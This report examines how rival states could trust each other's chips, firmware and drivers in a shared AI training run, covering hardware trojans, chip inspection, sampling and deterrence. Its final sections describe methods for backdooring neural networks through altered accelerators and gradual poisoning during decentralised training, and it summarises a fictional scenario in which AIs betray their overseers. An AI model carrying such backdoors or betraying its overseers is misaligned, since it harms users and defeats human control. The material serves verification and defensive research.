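# Trusting a rival's chips, firmware and drivers in a jointly supervised AI training run

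## What rivals who share a training cluster have to trust

In a jointly supervised training run, two parties train one AI model together on one set of machines while both watch the work. This is awkward for rival powers because the chips would probably come from one side. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators, chips specialised for AI arithmetic such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend processors, and few firms can make them. The side that supplied the chips would also supply their firmware, the software that runs on a chip's own small control processors, and their drivers, the programs on the host computer that pass work to the accelerator and manage it.

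The supplier is the party whose firms designed or made this equipment. The counterpart is the rival that helps supervise the run but did not supply the hardware. The host is the party whose territory the cluster is on, and may be the supplier, the counterpart or a third state.

Most research on checking AI agreements, such as *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), considers a verifier who wants to know what a prover ran on the prover's own chips. In a shared run, a party may know exactly which program both sides loaded, because it helped write that program, and still not know what the chips did with it.

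### What the cluster computes, and how it can go wrong

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them in small steps. At each step the cluster splits a batch of training data among groups of accelerators, each group holding a full copy of the model. Every group measures how badly the current weights predict its share of the data and works out a gradient, the direction in which to nudge each weight so as to do better. The groups then pool their gradients over fast links, an operation engineers call all-reduce, and all apply the same update. In its simplest form:

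new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here g₁ to g_N are the gradients from the N groups and η is the step size. The cycle repeats for weeks or months, and the cluster periodically saves the weights.

Because the gradients are averaged, whatever one group contributes reaches every copy of the model within a single step. Dividing by N weakens a false contribution but doesn't remove it. A group can shift the average by some amount by adding N times that amount to its own gradient, unless the training code caps the size of each contribution. Chips within a group depend on each other even more closely, since each holds a slice of the model and they swap intermediate results many times per step.

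Both sides would want assurance of the run's integrity, meaning that it computes what they agreed. Integrity could fail if, for example, a driver recognised a rare pattern in the training data and slightly altered the gradients whenever it appeared, giving the finished model a behaviour that neither side's code specified. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds checking equipment for AI clusters. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists the claim that training follows agreed code and data among those the firm wants to make provable. Amodo's pilot, on a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators, is a tool for checking such claims and involves no joint run.

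Confidentiality means that private information stays inside the cluster. Suppose one party contributes sensitive data, such as test questions about weapons. Firmware on one accelerator could copy that data into unused memory and leak it later, a few bits at a time, through the timing of network messages. The model's weights could leak the same way, which would be a breach if the parties had agreed that neither would take a private copy.

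Availability means that neither party can switch the run off alone. Firmware that refuses to start after a certain date would violate this, as would a host that cuts the power. Some safety proposals would deliberately add a mechanism that could be used this way. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that slow down unless they receive periodic permission to continue, and they acknowledge the risk of adversarial use.

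Sabotage would be hard to tell from ordinary faults if it happened no more often than they do. In their 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta's engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, almost eight a day. They traced six of these to silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong answer without raising an error.

### Who has proposed it

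Rivals have shared expensive machines before. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor project as cases where costs exceeded what any one state would bear. They also warn that a partner can plant a backdoor in infrastructure that the two sides build together.

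The idea of rivals developing AI together has advocates and rough sketches, but no detailed plan. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, describe two versions. In one, two or more states pool resources to build AI that would transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution. In the other, states confine the riskiest kind of AI to a single cooperative project and ban it everywhere else. They set aside the politics of both and rate agreements to pool resources as verifiable even today, because shared institutions usually give their members enough information to see that nobody is diverting the common resources. That information doesn't establish whether the resources themselves can be trusted, and Harack and colleagues also conclude that nobody can verify a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

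The best-known story of jointly designed AI is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025. It follows an American and a Chinese developer through an arms race and then splits into two endings. Both endings include a treaty under which the two countries' superintelligent AIs design a common successor, Consensus-1, and hardware for it. In the ending where the American project slows down, the new hardware can run only that AI. Chip factories on both sides convert to tamper-evident chips, and the two countries replace their old chips at a matched pace so that neither gains by backing out halfway. *AI 2027* argues that the parties need not find every hidden chip, since most of each country's own infrastructure would by then be enforcing the treaty.

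AI 2027 concedes that nobody could design a successor like Consensus-1 today, but says it becomes easy once people know how to align superintelligent systems, meaning to make them reliably pursue the goals people set. The scenario doesn't explain how humans on one side would check a chip that the other side's AI helped design, and its plot suggests they could not. In one ending, Consensus-1 serves the two AIs against all of humanity; in the other, the Chinese AI has secretly betrayed its own government. In both, a signatory installs jointly designed hardware under international monitoring and does not get what it agreed to.

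The scenario also includes an idea closer to a shared training run. In December 2027, its diplomats consider merging American and Chinese research into one international megaproject, but they do nothing because neither side is convinced that the technical mechanisms can guarantee the other's honesty.

Actual diplomacy is well short of this. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the American side calls "super intelligence", and to open a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, and neither text mentions joint development. In November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.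 The think tank IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue for joint guidelines and to prepare verification measures. No report of a joint training run between the two powers, planned or under way, has come to light in news coverage up to November 2026, though an unreported one could exist.

### From the chip to the training code

Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for all the hardware and software that must behave correctly if a security claim is to hold. In a shared run, that base has many layers, and the counterpart can see the upper ones, such as drivers, better than the lower ones, such as chips.

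The most basic thing rivals must trust is the chip's design. Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China each keep their designs secret, and a design exists in several forms: source code that describes what the circuit should do, a list of connected components, and a geometric layout for the factory. Much research on hardware trojans, which are deliberate and hidden changes to a chip, assumes an honest designer and a dishonest factory, so the chip can be checked against its design. In a shared run, the rival distrusts the designer too, so, as Baker and colleagues observe, it must establish both that the chip matches the design and that the design contains no backdoor. It must also check the chip's advertised speed, because a chip faster than its specification could do hidden work in the spare time.

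Fabration of the most advanced chips adds parties that may belong to neither rival.

TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's leading chips, while Huawei relies mainly on the Chinese foundry SMIC. Harack and colleagues know of no non-destructive way to image a chip with tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about grinding down a random sample of chips and examining each layer under a microscope, or about watching the chips being made.

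The rivals also have to trust the memory and packaging. A modern accelerator holds the weights and gradients it is working on in stacks of fast memory beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of these stacks. A counterpart can use X-ray images to find an extra piece of silicon in a package, but ordinary X-rays will not show an altered circuit within a legitimate piece.

The supplier's control is most direct in the firmware. The manufacturer normally signs it, the chip rejects any firmware without that signature, and the source code is usually closed. A rival can ask for remote attestation, a signed report of the firmware and settings in use. But Baker and colleagues point out that the firmware produces this report about itself, so malicious firmware might hide that it is malicious. They suggest revoking the manufacturer's key so that the verifier approves firmware instead,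 though a rival would then have to know that no second key exists.

Drivers and compilers run on the ordinary computers around the accelerators. Nvidia has published the source code for the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux operating system, but keeps its CUDA libraries and much of its compiler closed. Even publishing all the source code would not rule out a backdoor added by the compiler, the program that turns readable code into machine instructions. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it translates, including new copies of itself, and leave no trace in any source code.

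The operating system is easier to inspect because Linux is open source, but its millions of lines of code are hard to review. Baker and colleagues recommend relying instead on a hypervisor, a smaller program that isolates the software above it, because some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines. The top layer is the training code, which the two sides would write together and could both read in full, but how it runs depends on lower layers that the counterpart cannot inspect.

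### How the worry moves with the host

Each rival has to distrust the layers the other supplies, whether chips, firmware or drivers. Which attacks are practical depends on who hosts the cluster, because the host controls the doors, the power and the cables.

| Who hosts the cluster | What the counterpart fears most | What the supplier fears most |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Hidden functions in the chips, in a building where the supplier also controls power, network and access | Inspectors who learn the secrets of its chips |
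| The counterpart | Chips that leak data outward or stop on a signal | Seizure of the cluster and the weights; dismantling of its chips |
| A third state | The same hidden functions, and a host that yields to the supplier | Loss of physical control, and a host that yields to the counterpart |

When the supplier hosts the cluster, the counterpart is most vulnerable to losing access. Harack and colleagues, writing about states that offer foreigners the use of their data centres, treat the promise of continued access as a political commitment that no technical device can supply. If the cluster is on the counterpart's soil, the supplier can no longer cut off access this way but keeps subtler forms of leverage. Washington already permits some sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese buyers under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so this row of the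 table is closest to present commerce. Proposals for a neutral data centre correspond to the last row.

A supplier is also rarely a single actor, because firms design the chips and a government can pressure those firms. Commercial security usually relies on trusting at least one of the designer, manufacturer, cloud operator and user. Baker and colleagues consider the case in which all four collude against the verifier at a state's direction, and they found that the research problems this raises had received little or no work by early 2025.

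### Why absence is hard to prove

States that distrust a rival's product usually refuse to use it, which they can do without proving that it contains a backdoor. In late October 2026, for example, the United States was excluding the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from its civilian agencies, citing supply-chain and data-security risks, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A party to a joint training run has given up the option of refusing its rival's chips, firmware and drivers, so it needs some reason to believe they contain no backdoor.

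Harack and colleagues note that a state can show it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to show it lacks one, it must somehow account for every place the capability might be. A chip supplier, for example, can prove that an accelerator multiplies matrices by running it. Testing is much less useful if the counterpart fears a hidden circuit that activates only when a particular 128-bit pattern passes through. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such patterns, and 100,000 chips testing a billion patterns a second each would need roughly 10¹⁷ years to try them all, so the alternative is to inspect the circuitry.

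Harack and colleagues describe a remedy based on accounting for a cluster's computing capacity. If the parties know how much computing the cluster can do, and the agreed work uses nearly all of it, little remains for a secret second training job. This does little against a leak or an off switch, which need almost no computing.

Random sampling is also likely to miss a small number of altered chips. A counterpart that takes apart 300 accelerators picked at random from a cluster of 100,000, using a method that never misses a trojan, has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one if the supplier altered one chip in a hundred. If the supplier altered a single chip, the chance is 0.3 per cent. Harack and colleagues note that one modified device inside a protected group of chips might be enough to expose large amounts of data, and they judge inspection of finished chips infeasible against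 that threat.

### The adversary who fears exposure

The counterpart may not need complete proof. In 2007, the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced the covert adversary in work on protocols that let several parties compute a joint result from private inputs. Earlier theory had mostly considered opponents that follow the rules but try to learn from what they see, and opponents that will break any rule at any cost. The covert adversary will break any rule, but only if it expects to escape detection. A protocol against it can leave cheating possible as long as the honest parties are guaranteed to catch an attempt with at least a stated probability, which Aumann and Lindell call the deterrence factor.

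Let G be what the supplier gains from cheating undetected and L what it loses if exposed. Cheating has a negative expected value once the chance of detection exceeds G / (G + L). If L is four times G, that threshold is one in five. For a firm that sells accelerators around the world, L is plausibly very large, since proof of one planted trojan would frighten its other customers. The prospect of the counterpart taking chips apart after the run still deters cheating, but inspection at that point comes too late to protect any data that has leaked.

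The deterrence model fits some threats to a shared run much better than others. Inspection can deter a supplier who wants to bias the AI model or siphon off data, because those attacks depend on lasting secrecy. It does little to deter a supplier with an off switch, who would use it once, openly, after relations had collapsed and exposure no longer mattered. Deterrence is also weaker when a planted flaw can pass for an engineering mistake, because inspectors must both find the flaw and persuade others that it was deliberate. If they have a 50 per cent chance of finding it and a 30 per cent chance of then persuading others, the chance of doing both is only 15 per cent.

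The evidence on how much any check adds to that figure comes from laboratory work on trojans, a commercial security system, disputes between states over foreign equipment, instruments for counting warheads, and designs for clusters that two rivals could check or build together. These sources are rarely considered together, but we can compare them by asking the same five questions about each.

1. Who made the thing?
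2. Who distrusted it?
3. What access did the distrusting side have: the finished product, the source code, the factory, or only the supplier's word?
4. What did the check establish, and about which of integrity, confidentiality and availability?
5. What did it leave open, and could a supplier who feared exposure still have used the gap?

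## Searching finished chips for hidden circuits

A hidden circuit takes up space on a chip, so an inspector with a good enough microscope might find it. The most useful public test of this idea is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. Most firms that design chips send the drawings to an outside manufacturer, called a foundry, and the paper tested whether a designer could tell afterwards if the foundry had secretly added something.

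### The 2023 test

A digital chip consists mostly of standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform one logical operation or store one bit. A foundry offers a library of a few hundred types. The designer's software arranges many thousands of copies in rows and connects them with layers of metal wiring above. The layout file records the type and position of every cell, so a cell on the finished chip whose type doesn't match the file is a sign of tampering.

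Moos had designed several chips during his doctorate, and foundries had made them in four generations of technology (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where lower numbers mean smaller features). The finished chips could not be altered, so Moos changed their design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Each chip then differed from its file in a few places, as it would if a foundry had departed from the design it was given. His colleagues looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

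The researchers used chemicals and mechanical grinding to expose the lowest layers of each chip, where the cells are. They then took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and records the electrons that come back. They had difficulty lining up the pictures with the layout file. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single hair or speck of dust could cover a whole row of cells.

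Software then compared each cell with what the file specified for that location. It used the first example of each cell type as a reference and scored the others by how closely they resembled it. If the score was inconclusive, it compared the vias, small metal plugs that connect the cell to the wiring and appear as bright dots. It flagged cells that scored badly for a human analyst to check.

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, give a breakdown by chip for 24 of the changes, those in which Moos had swapped one standard cell for another:

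| Chip generation | Cells swapped | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 0 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 3 | 343 |

These three misses are the only ones in the whole study, so the team must have found the other 16 changes as well.

One false alarm in 3,000 cells is a good rate for a small chip, but an AI accelerator is much larger. If it had a billion cells, people would have to check over 300,000 false alarms at that rate. The rate would probably be worse, too, because the newest chip in the study produced the most false alarms.

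### Cells that look alike

Puschner's team thought a cleaner laboratory and a better microscope might have caught the three missed changes. Dorschel and colleagues, who include Moos and two other members of the 2023 team, re-examined the published images to find out whether the images or the cells themselves caused the misses.

The researchers lined up 50 examples of each cell type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which gave a map of each type without the effects of dirt and noise. They then overlaid the maps for every pair of types with the same width but different functions, and calculated the share of vias that matched. A pair with 12 matching vias out of 16 scores 0.75, and a pair with identical patterns scores 1.

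The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Five pairs scored exactly 1 at 28 nanometres, one at 90 and one at 40. The closest pair at 65 nanometres scored 0.97. Most of the look-alikes are logical opposites. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged and an inverter flips it, but some buffers and inverters have the same dots in the same places in the pictures.

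In the original pictures, the new method found all 24 swapped cells, including the three that Puschner's team missed in 2023, so the pictures contained more information than Puschner's software extracted. The new method also cut the false alarms at 28 nanometres from 343 to 91. It did badly only on the 65-nanometre chip, where it mistook bright specks for vias and raised more than 5,000 false alarms.

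The 2023 test was easier than a real search would be. Moos had swapped cells more or less at random, while a knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that look alike. When Dorschel and colleagues simulated swaps between the pairs of cells with identical via patterns, their own method mostly failed, and sharper pictures of the same vias would not help. The figure of 37 out of 40 therefore measures how well the method finds changes that nobody tried to hide from a microscope.

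Dorschel and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with look-alikes by changing the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three at 65 nanometres, disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory. They changed only the design files and did not manufacture the altered chip. The trojan was crude, because any program that tried something forbidden would succeed and so reveal it. A trojan that waited for a secret trigger would need many more altered cells.

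Dorschel and colleagues also propose that designers avoid look-alike cells. Excluding nine cell types from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. A foundry could still insert an excluded cell, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belonged there. This suits a designer who distrusts its foundry, but a counterpart who distrusts the designer would have to get the designer to accept the rule before designing the chip, and then check that the designer had followed it.

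Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as features shrink, but they base this on only one 28-nanometre library. Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's current Ascend chips are made on much finer processes, roughly the 5- and 7-nanometre classes. Electron microscopes can still image features close to that size. A picture in the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025) shows individual vias on a 10-nanometre chip and covers about 64 by 50 micrometres. Covering one layer of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100 (814 square millimetres) would take around 250,000 such pictures.

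### Changes that leave every shape in place

Some trojans would not change the vias or any other shape. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to make it conduct electricity, and the choice of dopant determines how a transistor behaves. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014), which extends a 2013 paper, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed trojans that alter only the dopants. They claimed that "the modified circuit appears legitimate on all wiring layers" (quoted in Threatpost, *Researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans*) and that comparing it with a chip known to be clean would not expose it either.

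One of their two examples was the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The trojan cut the unpredictability of its output from 128 bits to a number the attacker chose. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and the standard randomness tests from NIST, the American standards institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*. If the attacker chose 32 bits, there would be about four billion possible outputs, few enough for a computer to try quickly. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so this would threaten confidentiality in a shared cluster.

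*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can distinguish the dopants in these trojans, about a year after the trojans were claimed to be invisible. The method relies on an effect called passive voltage contrast. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the chip's surface and leaves it positively charged. A metal contact looks bright if it sits on a large conducting region, because replacement electrons flow in easily, and dark if the region is small, because the charge stays. The dopant and the silicon around it determine the size of the region, so the four possible combinations appear as four different shades.

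Sugawara and colleagues' test chip was a 180-nanometre design, very coarse by today's standards, with its contacts exposed by polishing. As their conference slides illustrate, an electron microscope showed the differences but an optical microscope hardly did. Telling all four combinations apart takes four times the usual magnification, and so up to 16 times as many pictures as a layer of metal wiring needs.

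That cost is the main objection to relying on the method. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes such detection as possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice for large designs made with the latest technology. Dorschel and colleagues expect good dopant pictures of an entire chip to be costly. Researchers are still using and improving the technique. In October 2026, Johnson, Arnold and colleagues reported experiments to find the best microscope settings for it on a silicon standard, in *Passive Voltage Contrast for Dopant Calibration*. *CRESS* (2026), a method for rating attacks that involve reverse engineering, also names passive voltage contrast as the way to observe dopant trojans.

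Finding odd dopants would not prove bad intent, however. Sugawara's test chip contained no trojan. Its designers had used dopants for a legitimate commercial reason, to hide a circuit's function from competitors who might copy it. A supplier could give the same reason for unexplained dopants, so it would have less to fear from being caught.

### Trojans too small for electrical tests

The analogue trojan A2 exploits a different weakness. In *A2*, a 2016 University of Michigan paper, Yang, Hicks and colleagues observe that visual inspection and measurements of a chip's power use or emissions catch large trojans, which need extra logic to stay hidden during tests. Analysis and testing of the design catch small ones, because those are always on. A2 is small, consisting of two additional cells, a capacitor and a logic gate, but it stays dormant until particular events have occurred often enough.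 It then gives an ordinary program the powers of the operating system.

A2 would appear as two objects where the layout file has none, so a comparison like Puschner's should be able to find it if the inspector has the file and picks a chip that contains the trojan. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *T-TER*, consider it infeasible to inspect every chip from the foundry this thoroughly, and they explain why cheaper tests fail. Measurements of power, timing or radio emissions usually need a clean chip for comparison, and two extra cells change the readings less than ordinary variation between chips does. Testing the chip's normal functions doesn't require a clean chip, but it reveals the trojan only if the tester triggers it by accident.

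Trippel and colleagues instead propose that designers surround sensitive wires with guard wires, so that a foundry cannot attach anything to the sensitive wires without disturbing the guard wires. This adds about one per cent to the cost of the design. Like avoiding look-alike cells, it works only if the designer wants to keep trojans out. Self-test circuits have a further weakness, because whoever makes the chip can alter them too.

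### Looking without destroying

Every search described so far destroys the chip, so a counterpart must assume that the chips still in the cluster are the same as the ones it tested. Harack and colleagues doubt that assumption. Nobody can prove two advanced chips identical, they argue, so taking apart dozens would guarantee nothing about the rest. Imaging a leading chip layer by layer could in theory reveal the whole design, but they say it is unclear whether this is feasible. They think inspectors can reliably image simple, single-layer chips with much larger features. Those chips would be slower, and the slowdown would be greatest for AI accelerators, which have gained the most from miniaturisation.

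Researchers have tried several ways to look inside a chip without breaking it. X-rays can produce detailed three-dimensional images, but the methods with fine enough resolution need a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator. Infrared imaging doesn't need a synchrotron, but it shows less detail.

Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, could shine a laser through the back of a chip. They stopped the chip's clock and made its supply voltage ripple, which makes transistors that are on reflect the light differently from those that are off. The reflections give a map of the chip's state whether or not a trojan is active. By comparing this map with an earlier one of the clean chip, they could detect a change to a single logic gate.

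Krachenfels and colleagues tested their laser technique for finding trojans on field-programmable gate arrays, chips that customers can rewire by changing stored settings, made with 28- and 20-nanometre technology. In those chips a trojan can be just a change to the settings. The researchers argue that the technique would also work on chips with fixed circuits, but they did not demonstrate it. Even if it does, a supplier might refuse to allow it, because a counterpart who could use it to search for trojans might also be able to steal the keys that protect the accelerator. The researchers have also used the technique to read a secret key out of a microcontroller's memory.

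Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, searched for trojans without a clean chip for comparison. They placed a diamond on a chip and used tiny defects in the diamond, which glow differently in different magnetic fields, to image the fields produced by the chip's currents. An algorithm then grouped the images without being told which came from clean circuits. It could detect trojans whose trigger took up as little as 0.5 per cent of the logic. On an accelerator with a billion cells, that would be five million cells, whereas the A2 trojan needs two.

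Sorting also works only if some of the chips are clean. If the supplier put the same trojan in every accelerator, they would all fall into one group and none would look unusual.

### The missing reference

Puschner's team could trust its layout files because one of its members had designed the chips. Dorschel and colleagues also state the assumption that the design was trustworthy when it left the designer. They limit the attacker to swapping cells, arguing that no practical defence exists against a foundry that can do anything. In a shared training run, the counterpart distrusts the designer, so it has no layout file it can trust as a starting point.

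Even if the supplier hands over its layout file, perhaps for viewing in a guarded room, the counterpart learns from a matching chip only that the factory built what the file describes. Moos created differences by changing the file and leaving the chip alone, so the comparison could reveal only that the two disagreed. A dishonest supplier would put the trojan in the file as well, and the comparison would find no difference.

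The counterpart could at least stop the supplier from changing the file later. Harack and colleagues describe cryptographic commitments, short strings computed from a file that reveal nothing about its contents but would no longer match if anyone changed it. A supplier could provide such a string for its layout before manufacture and open the file to inspectors after they had picked their chips. The inspectors would still have to work out what billions of transistors do and whether any don't belong, which is much harder than comparing two pictures.

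A second accelerator from the same cluster could also serve as a reference. Comparing the two would expose a supplier who had altered some chips and left others clean, but it would miss a trojan present in every chip. Accelerators that the supplier sold to other customers would be better references, especially if the counterpart bought them through intermediaries so that the supplier could not choose which ones it received. If these match the cluster's chips, any trojan in the cluster is also in chips sold to the supplier's ordinary customers. That wouldn't rule out a trojan, but the supplier would have more to lose if one were found.

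### How many chips to destroy

A counterpart could dismantle a random sample and use it to judge the rest. Let N be the number of chips in the cluster, K the number that the supplier has altered, n the number that inspectors destroy, and d the chance that they recognise an altered chip when they have one in front of them. For small samples, the chance of catching at least one is very nearly

P = 1 − (1 − d × K / N)ⁿ

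In the earlier example, inspectors who never miss a trojan (d = 1) destroy 300 of 100,000 chips. If the supplier altered one per cent of the chips, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If it altered only ten chips, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. At perhaps $30,000 per accelerator, the sample would cost about $9 million, a small part of the price of the cluster. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten altered chips, inspectors would have to destroy about 26,000 accelerators, a quarter of the cluster.

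The inspectors' skill matters as much as the sample size. Puschner's team found half of the swapped cells on its 28-nanometre chip. If d, the chance that inspectors recognise an altered chip when they examine it, is 0.5 rather than 1, the same sample's chance of catching a supplier who altered one per cent of the chips drops from 95 to 78 per cent. If the supplier used only cells that look identical to the originals, d is close to zero and even a very large sample will probably find nothing.

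Sampling is good at catching attacks that need many altered chips. To shut a cluster down for good, a supplier would need trojans in a large share of its chips, because operators of big clusters already replace failed chips every day. Hiding a useful amount of extra computing power would also take many chips. Making two versions of a chip is expensive because the factory needs a separate set of masks, the stencils that print the circuit. Ashok and colleagues expect a foundry to pay for this only when the gain is large enough.

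A leak may need only one altered chip, which a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss.

Tampering with the training itself falls somewhere in between. If the code sets no limit on how much each group of accelerators can contribute to the average gradient, one altered group can shift it a long way. With a limit, the supplier would need to control a larger share of the groups, but could still do so with few altered chips. Suppose the 100,000 accelerators work in 1,000 groups of 100, and one altered chip can distort its whole group's result. This is plausible because the chips in a group depend on each other's work. The supplier could then control one per cent of the groups with ten altered chips, and the sample would catch it only 3 per cent of the time. Researchers have studied Trojans that alter neural networks in this way.

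If a supplier alters every chip, any sample will contain the trojan, so detection depends only on whether inspectors can recognise it without a clean chip to compare it with. If the supplier alters only a few chips, the others provide that comparison, but the sample will probably miss the altered ones.

Even a small chance of detection may be enough to deter a supplier who fears exposure. Under the G / (G + L) rule for covert adversaries, a 3 per cent chance deters a supplier whose loss from exposure would be more than about 33 times its gain from cheating. If the loss were only four times the gain, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and inspectors would have to destroy about 2,200 chips to have that chance of catching a supplier who had altered ten.

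These figures cover only what inspectors find at the time. A supplier cannot remove a silicon trojan from chips the counterpart has kept or pictures the counterpart has already taken. In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues found three altered cells that Puschner's team had missed in 2023 by examining the team's published pictures.

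## An AI accelerator built to alter the model it runs

The trojans described so far interfered with general chip functions, such as memory protection or random numbers, but a trojan in an AI accelerator could target the model itself. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, believed they were the first to try this. In their experiments, changing the circuits for an average of 0.03 per cent of the neurons in one layer of a small network made it misread a chosen image of a handwritten digit, while its answers on the test images stayed the same. They assumed the attacker knew the finished network before altering the chip. That is realistic for a chip built around one network, but factories make data-centre accelerators before most of the models that will run on them exist.

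### The traffic-sign experiment

Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) solved this problem in *Evil from Within* with a trojan that stays dormant until someone loads it with data about a particular model. They added it to a commercial accelerator design by Xilinx, now part of AMD, and ran the design on a field-programmable gate array.

An insider at the designer, a subcontractor or the factory first adds the dormant circuit. Once the chip is in use, the attacker gets a copy of the model running on it, works out a small set of weight changes that would give the model a backdoor, and loads the new values into the chip. Whenever that model runs, the chip then swaps in the new values as the weights arrive from memory, leaving the copy of the model outside the chip unchanged.

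The researchers' model recognised German traffic signs. The backdoor made it mistake a stop sign for a right-of-way sign if the picture contained a trigger, a square patch covering 6.25 per cent of the image. The trojan replaced 30 weights. The researchers give this as 0.069 per cent of the model's parameters, but that seems to be the percentage of the last layer only, which has about 44,000 of the network's many millions of weights.

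The trigger worked 78.15 per cent of the time. Replacing more weights raised this to about 83 per cent, but replacing more than 40 brought no further gain. The backdoor had almost no effect on pictures without the trigger. The original model classified 97.43 per cent of test pictures correctly, and 94.49 per cent after conversion to the low-precision numbers that the accelerator uses. The backdoored versions also scored around 94 per cent, so a user would probably blame the conversion for the whole drop. The trojan made the circuit 0.24 per cent larger and did not slow it down.

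A user could inspect the software and the weights and find nothing wrong. Warnecke and colleagues consider it impractical to image the chip and spot a trojan in an unfamiliar design. The user could run the same model in software and compare its outputs with the accelerator's on many inputs, but this would expose the trojan only if some of those inputs contained the trigger, and it would not reveal what the trigger was. Shuffling the order in which weights reach the chip would stop this trojan from recognising its targets, but the user still wouldn't know it was there.

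The researchers loaded the backdoor by rewriting the configuration of the gate array, which isn't possible on a chip with fixed circuits. They argue that a fixed chip could include a hidden way to load new values, but they did not build one. They also argue that Google's TPU accelerators are similar enough to be vulnerable.

Later researchers have made the trojan smaller. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) divided the backdoor between the model and the chip. Up to three of the model's neurons were adjusted so that a trigger in the image produced unusually high values. A trojan in the chip detected those values and changed the answer. On a chip without the trojan, the model behaved normally even with the trigger present, so programs that scan models for backdoors did not catch it. The trojan added as little as 0.01 per cent to the chip's area and power use. However, the paper covered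 specialised chips for small devices and excluded commercial GPUs.

*Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper on a brain-inspired type of network, comes closer to a shared cluster because the adversary both designs the chip and hosts the customer's training. But the adversary doesn't tamper with the training, and the trojan is in the chip that later runs the trained model.

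### Steering a model while it trains

Nobody appears to have demonstrated a hardware trojan that steers a model during training, and the traffic-sign trojan would be badly suited to it. If an accelerator swapped a few weights during training, it would calculate gradients from slightly wrong values, but the swap itself would not alter the stored weights. Ordinary training data would not contain the trigger, so the gradients would carry no information about it, and the saved model would probably contain no backdoor. To plant one, the trojan would have to falsify the gradients or the weight updates.

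The weights also change at every step, so values an attacker calculated last week may be useless today. How fast they go out of date depends on the stage of training. Warnecke and colleagues trained their traffic-sign model for 20 more passes over fresh data and tested the backdoor after each one, and its success rate stayed high. But they used gentle training that preserved the model's performance, and weights move much further when a model is learning from scratch.

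The nearest demonstration of steering involves a dishonest participant using chips that worked correctly. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) studies the later stage of training, which adapts an existing model to a task, when several parties each hold some of the model's layers. The attacker held a quarter of the layers of a model with about one billion weights. Before the shared training began, the attacker worked out how those layers would have to change for the model to answer dangerous requests that contained the word SUDO. It then added a tenth of that change every 25 steps until the full change had been made.

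The finished model answered 94 per cent of the dangerous requests when the trigger word was present, compared with about 20 per cent for an honestly trained model. It learned its intended task almost as well as before. After a further round of safety training, it still answered more than 60 per cent of the dangerous requests. When the attacker added the whole change at the start, safety training removed the backdoor, so the gradual method was harder to undo as well as harder to notice.

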